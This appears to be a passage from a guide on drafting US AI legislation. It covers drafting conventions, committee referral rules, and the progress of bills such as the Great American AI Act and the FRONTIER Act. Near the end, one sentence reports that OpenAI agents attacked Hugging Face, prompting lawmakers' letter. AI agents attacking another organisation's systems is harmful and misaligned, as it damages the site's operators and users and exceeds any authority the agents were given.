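The drafter must also decide whether the bill stands alone or amends an existing law. If the incident rule went into the National Institute of Standards and Technology Act, that law's definitions and general provisions would apply to it, which might save work or have effects the drafter didn't intend. Drafters put the text they add to an existing law in quotation marks, and inside them "this Act" means the law being amended. A penalty for violating "this Act" could then apply to violations unrelated to incident reports. A temporary program may be better as a freestanding law, so that expired provisions don't clutter the permanent one.

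Amateur drafters often try to amend the wrong document. The United States Code arranges federal law by subject, but Congress has enacted only some of its titles as law in their own right. For the rest, a bill has to amend the original statute. The NIST Act appears in title 15, which Congress has not enacted, so a bill to change it must amend the Act itself and cite the Code only to help readers.

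A few small words have large effects:

- "Means" closes a list and "includes" leaves it open. If "serious incident" *means* the three events in the specification, a company needn't report a fourth kind. If it *includes* them, the company has to guess what else counts. The House office advises against "includes, but is not limited to", because a court might then read a limit into places where a bill has only "includes".
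- "Shall" creates a duty and "may" gives permission. A Secretary who "may" publish a reporting form can decide never to do so. "May not" is a prohibition, and the House office prefers it to "shall not".

Findings, the opening statements about why a bill is needed, are usually unnecessary, but they can help show that Congress has the constitutional power to act, for instance because AI services cross state lines. The House office also discourages purpose statements that summarize the bill, since a court may treat any difference between the summary and the rules as meaningful. Staff who want findings or a purpose statement must write the first draft themselves.

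A bill takes effect on the day of enactment unless it sets another date. Without the 180-day delay, companies would have to file reports before the Secretary had published a form.

A law that tells an agency to do something also authorizes Congress to appropriate unlimited money for it, unless the law sets a limit. The $10 million clause sets that limit. Without the clause, the Secretary would still need an appropriation to pay staff to read the reports. House rules let a member object to money in a general appropriations bill for something no law has authorized, but the appropriation is valid if nobody objects or the House waives the rule.

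Drafters rely on these conventions more than judges do. Hart's *State Legislative Drafting Manuals and Statutory Interpretation* reports that by 2014 only three Supreme Court cases and six federal appeals cases had cited Congress's drafting manuals. A bill's text should therefore be clear to a reader who has never seen the manuals.

### Who writes federal statutes?

*Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman, 2013), the largest study of the question, surveyed 137 congressional counsels over five months in 2011 and 2012, asking them all the same 171 questions. The counsels worked for 26 committees and the two Offices of the Legislative Counsel, and were split about evenly between the chambers and the parties. The survey confirmed that members don't draft bills themselves. One respondent said, "No staffer drafts legislative language. Legislative Counsel drafts everything."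 The counsels also knew that judges consult dictionaries, but didn't use them when drafting, which is another reason to define terms in the bill.

Cross and Gluck later interviewed twenty partisan staff, who gave a similar account. Even senior policy aides usually send bullet points and leave the wording to the lawyers.

For a smaller study, Shobe interviewed three committee aides, two House drafters and two CRS lawyers in 2011, and drew on his own internship in the House drafting office. By the drafters' own estimate, "essentially all" legislation passed through their office, but practice varies. Aides on the Senate Judiciary Committee, where many staff are lawyers, had told earlier researchers that they used the Senate drafting office mostly for formatting.

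Shobe also counted definitions and exceptions in the laws of selected years. Defined terms rose from 285 in 1973 to 1,435 in 2009, and exception sections rose from 9 to 126. He credits the professional drafters with much of this increase. Laws also got longer, so the increases per page were smaller. Defined terms per page rose by about half, and exceptions per page rose more than fourfold.

All this research predates the recent surge in requests. By April 2025 the House office had opened its first "formatting only" track, for clients who bring their own text and don't want legal review. Burke didn't say how often clients use it, but a bill that passes through the office may now get much less legal scrutiny than the older studies suggest.

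### Finished text or a clear description?

Writing finished bill text forces the author to settle details that a memo can leave vague, and gives a busy aide something to forward the same day. Lobbyists routinely supply such text as a starting point. With the formatting track, a House member can also introduce it sooner.

A congressional drafter often has to take apart text written outside Congress to work out what policy it is meant to enact. If a draft covers companies that "develop or deploy" a model, the aide who forwarded it may not know whether "deploy" was deliberate, and that word could extend the duty to thousands of customers. If the text skips legal review, an amendment to the wrong document or a misplaced reference to "this Act" may remain until markup, when committee staff have to fix it.

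For most technologists, a one-page description is a better choice than full bill text, because it contains what they know and the drafter doesn't. They should also suggest wording for technical definitions, since few lawyers can say which operations count toward the total computation used to train a model. Full text makes more sense for an amendment due within hours, or for a bill from an earlier Congress that the lawyers have already reviewed. Even then, attaching the description helps the drafter tell which wording is deliberate and which is a mistake.

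## Which committees decide on an AI proposal?

An AI bill's subjects determine which committees receive it. The House sends a bill to every committee whose subjects it covers and names one of them the primary committee. The Senate normally sends it only to the committee responsible for its main subject. Neither chamber has a committee for AI, so a sponsor can often steer a proposal toward a particular committee by changing which agency would run it or how the government would enforce it.

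### How each chamber refers a bill

House Rule X lists each committee's subjects, and Rule XII requires the Speaker to refer bills accordingly. In practice the House parliamentarian decides, and members can argue their case when the wording is ambiguous, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*. Each committee that receives a referral gets the whole bill but should act only on the provisions within its subjects.

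The primary committee rarely has a deadline. Once it reports the bill, the Speaker usually sets a time limit for the additional committees, and a committee that misses the limit loses the bill. The limit can be very short. On April 15, 2026, the Energy and Commerce Committee reported H.R. 2289, a communications bill, and the Natural Resources Committee, which had an additional referral, lost the bill the same day, according to LegiPlex. The Speaker can also send a bill to another committee after the primary committee has reported it, always with a deadline.

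In the Senate, Rule XXV lists the committees' subjects, and Rule XVII sends a bill to the committee whose subject "predominates". *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (Oleszek, 2021) explains that this is usually the subject that takes up the most text. Taxes are the exception, because even a short revenue provision sends the whole bill to the Finance Committee. A tax credit for AI safety testing could therefore send a bill to Finance instead of the Commerce Committee. In the House, the same credit would normally just add the Ways and Means Committee to the committees that receive the bill.

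Two Senate committees can share a bill if no senator objects, but this is rare. In 1988 the Senate agreed that a bill on National Science Foundation programs would go first to the committee now responsible for health, education and labor, and then to Commerce. A senator can also use Rule XIV to put a bill on the Senate's calendar without sending it to a committee, but the bill would probably still need that committee's support to get floor time.

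Past referrals guide later ones. In the House, even a mistaken referral sets a precedent if nobody corrects it, and the committee that originated a law has the first claim on bills to amend it. House committees also write agreements about disputed subjects, as Homeland Security and Transportation did over the Coast Guard in 2007. One referral can influence which committee handles AI for years, so chairs have a reason to fight over early AI bills.

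These rules govern legislative jurisdiction, the power to receive bills and report them. Oversight jurisdiction, the power to hold hearings and investigate, has looser boundaries, so several committees can examine the same company or agency. A fellow whose committee cannot report an AI bill may still be able to plan a hearing on the problem it addresses.

### AI subjects and their committees

The table draws on the 2021 edition of the *Rules of the House of Representatives* and on the *Standing Rules of the Senate*. The examples are actual referrals from the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* of the American Action Forum, a think tank.

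| Subject | House committee | Senate committee | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection and interstate commerce | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | House: QUIET Act, on AI robocalls. Senate: CHATBOT Act, on children's use of chatbots |
| Standards and research | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | House: CREATE AI Act, on computing for researchers. Senate: TEST AI Act, on ways to evaluate AI systems |
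| Crime, liability and copyright | Judiciary | Judiciary | House: NO FAKES Act, on copies of people's voices and faces. Senate: CLEAR Act, on copyrighted training data |
| Military use | Armed Services | Armed Services | House: a bill on Pentagon software contracts with firms tied to China. Senate: Defense Technology Hubs Act |
| Export controls | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | House: AI Overwatch Act, on chips |
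| The government's own use | Oversight and Government Reform | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | House: No Adversarial AI Act, on foreign AI in federal agencies |
| Jobs | Education and Workforce | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | House: AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senate: AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act |
| Taxes | Ways and Means | Finance | House: AI Workforce Training Act, a tax credit for employers |

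Senate referrals are harder to predict because one subject determines where the whole bill goes. Senator Josh Hawley's bill to ban trade in AI technology with China went to Judiciary, although Banking has jurisdiction over export controls. A bill to keep the Chinese AI company DeepSeek out of federal contracts went to Commerce. Looking up where similar bills were sent is a useful check before relying on the table.

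Energy and Commerce is the House committee most likely to handle new duties for AI companies. It covers interstate commerce, consumer protection, communications, and much of energy and health policy, so it can take up chatbots, the power supply of data centers, and AI in medicine.

House Science covers NSF, most civilian research and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI. In 1958, the House moved the standards agency from Energy and Commerce's predecessor to the new science committee. As a result, House Science handles the agency that tests AI models, while Energy and Commerce handles most rules for the companies that make them.

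Senate Commerce has jurisdiction over both NIST and commercial regulation, so a bill that gives NIST a role in regulating AI companies may need to go through two committees in the House but only one in the Senate.

The two Judiciary committees cover crimes, lawsuits, patents, copyright and antitrust. If a bill creates a new crime, the House normally refers it to Judiciary along with any other relevant committees. The Senate can send such a bill to Commerce instead if most of the text concerns commerce. The TAKE IT DOWN Act made publishing certain images a crime, but it went to Senate Commerce because it also required online platforms to remove them.

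The Armed Services committees cover the Defense Department and military research, including how the Pentagon develops, buys and uses AI. They have little say over civilian AI except through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Members publish discussion drafts for comment before they introduce a bill, so these drafts are not referred to a committee. Ripon Advance reported that the draft was 269 pages long. Two more members from each party supported it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

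Most of the attention went to the duties the draft would place on the largest AI developers. They would have to report incidents, disclose how they manage risks and undergo two private audits a year, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan calls the rest of the draft a "grab bag". It would write CAISI into law and give it $100 million a year, override state laws on AI development for three years, raise the fines for fraud committed with AI, and support research and training for workers. The draft left out copyright, and also children's safety, which Energy and Commerce was already handling in other bills.

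A bill with these provisions would probably have gone to at least four House committees: Energy and Commerce, Science, Judiciary, and Education and Workforce. It also had opponents in industry, civil society and organized labor, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Three weeks later, House Science approved its ten AI bills. The two that overlapped most clearly with the draft were the CAISI bill, which would also rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and a bill to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers computing power and data. Roll Call reported that the committee passed the first unanimously and the second by 29 to 0.

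Members disagreed more about money. The CAISI bill would authorize $20 million a year, while Congress had provided at most $10 million for fiscal 2026. Obernolte offered an amendment with the draft's figure of $100 million but withdrew it, saying the right amount would be clearer when the bill was ready for the floor. Only two amendments to the ten bills failed on recorded votes, according to House Science Committee Democrats, and both were Democratic amendments to a bill on AI education. But Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, never offered her amendment to have NIST study how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She said the majority had threatened to pull the bill if she did.

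None of the ten bills would impose a duty on AI companies. The programs for documenting models, identifying AI-made content and reporting flaws would all be voluntary, and the CAISI bill would bar the center from regulating or enforcing anything, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

On July 23, the same six sponsors introduced the mandatory part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It covers developers of the most advanced models, and its requirements increase with the developer's size. They include independent audits and incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override state laws that impose similar duties, according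 to BillTrack50.

The House referred the bill to Energy and Commerce as the primary committee and additionally to Science, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. The bill's official title refers to AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", which nearly matches Rule X's description of one of Energy and Commerce's subjects. Future bills on frontier developers will probably go to the same committees.

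By September 9 the House had not acted further on the bill. On September 16 Obernolte, Trahan and eight other members asked House leaders to move quickly on AI legislation, after OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In their letter, they distinguished bills that committees had reported from bills that were ready for committees to consider (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act seems to have been in the second group. It appears to still be waiting in the Energy and Commerce Committee, with less than a month left before this Congress ends.

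### Three routes for an incident-reporting bill

The incident-reporting proposal could go through CAISI, the criminal courts, or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The committee assignments in this table are predictions based on the rules and similar bills.

| Route | What the bill would do | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Let companies report incidents to NIST voluntarily | Science | Commerce |
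| FTC | Require reports, and treat failure to report as an unfair or deceptive practice | Energy and Commerce | Commerce |
| Criminal law | Make it a crime to conceal an incident knowingly | Judiciary | Judiciary |

House Science has already approved a version of the CAISI route, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333), which would have NIST collect reports of vulnerabilities, failures and security incidents. This route is the easiest of the three to get through committee, but a company that wanted to hide an incident could choose not to take part. The committee could not easily have added fines at the markup, because a member can object on the House floor to changes that go beyond the committee's jurisdiction.

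The original proposal combines a civil penalty with a duty to report to the Secretary of Commerce through NIST. In the House, it would probably go to Energy and Commerce and additionally to Science, as the FRONTIER Act did. Its text should authorize the Secretary, not CAISI, to fine companies, because the CAISI bill would bar the center from enforcement.

The FTC route has more precedents, such as the CHATBOT Act, which also lets state attorneys general sue. But CAISI already works with developers to test their models, so it is probably better placed to judge a technical report. A bill could have companies report to CAISI and leave enforcement to the FTC, though the House would then probably also refer it to the Science Committee.

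A short bill that only made concealment a crime would go to Judiciary in both chambers. If the bill also created the duty to report, the House would also refer it to Energy and Commerce, and the Senate might send the whole bill to Commerce.

### Does it help if the sponsor sits on the committee?

Having a sponsor on the committee probably helps a bill, though this Congress's AI bills provide only a few cases. A sponsor on the committee can offer new text at the markup and bargain over other members' amendments. For eight of the ten Science Committee bills, a committee member offered a substitute for the whole text. Obernolte sits on the committee, and both of his bills there passed without a vote against them.

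Having a sponsor who chairs the committee seems to help a bill more than having sponsors who only sit on it. Cruz sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which went to the committee he chairs and became law. Mast sponsored the AI Overwatch Act, which went to his Foreign Affairs Committee and is now a candidate for inclusion in the defense bill. Four of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors sit on Energy and Commerce, but none of them chairs it, and the bill appears not to have had a markup.

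These cases can't show how much the seat itself helps, because members often join committees that handle subjects they care about and may work harder on those bills anyway. Still, a technologist choosing between two interested offices has good reason to prefer the one whose member sits on the primary committee, and should find out early what the chair thinks. Sponsors from both parties are also useful now, because one of them will be in the majority when the chairs change in January.

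### Should a bill avoid extra committees?

Representative Ted Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) went to seven House committees. Besides the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, it went to Ways and Means because of a corporate tax credit for training, to Judiciary because of a right to sue over deepfakes, and to Agriculture, Oversight, and Education and Workforce because of other provisions. Each extra committee gives another chair a chance to ask for changes or delay the bill.

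That risk is real but easy to exaggerate. If House leaders want a bill to advance, the Speaker can give the additional committees very little time to consider it, as happened with H.R. 2289. The primary committee is a much bigger obstacle because it usually has no deadline. A sponsor therefore gains more from winning over that committee's chair than from removing every provision that might bring in another committee.

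Narrow drafting can also remove the provisions that make a policy work. Adding whistleblower protections to the incident-reporting bill might send it to the Education and Workforce Committee as well, but employees may be the only people who can reveal an incident their company has hidden. Obernolte has put such protections in a separate bill, which went to that committee. Separate bills can move at their own speed, but Congress may then pass the easiest one and leave the rest. In this case, Congress could create a voluntary reporting program without passing any requirement to report.

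For incident reporting, the whistleblower protections are probably worth a referral to an additional House committee, but a criminal penalty is not, because the civil penalty already punishes failure to report. In the Senate, which subject dominates the bill matters more than how many subjects it covers, and the sponsor should above all avoid a tax provision that would send the bill to Finance.

### Would a dedicated AI committee help?

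Congress has created committees for new subjects before. The House set up a select committee on space in March 1958 and that July replaced it with a standing committee, now House Science. It set up a select committee on homeland security in 2002 and a standing one in 2005. A standing AI committee could build expert staff and give sponsors one obvious place to take a bill.

It would be hard to decide what such a committee should control, though. Even the Homeland Security Committee got border security but not immigration policy, and customs but not customs revenue. AI is part of medicine, banking, weapons and many other subjects that already have committees. An AI committee would have to take over much of those committees' work, or it would become one more committee that bills are referred to. The incoming committee leaders who oppose a special House panel on AI would have more to lose from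 a standing committee.

A select committee is easier to create, but most Senate select committees cannot report bills. The 2002 House select committee had more power. It collected the standing committees' recommendations on the bill to create the Department of Homeland Security, made its own recommendation to the full House and disbanded that November. A similar temporary committee would suit a broad package like the Great American AI Act better than a permanent one. The existing committees would keep control of their own subjects, and one group of members would be responsible for combining their work into a single bill.
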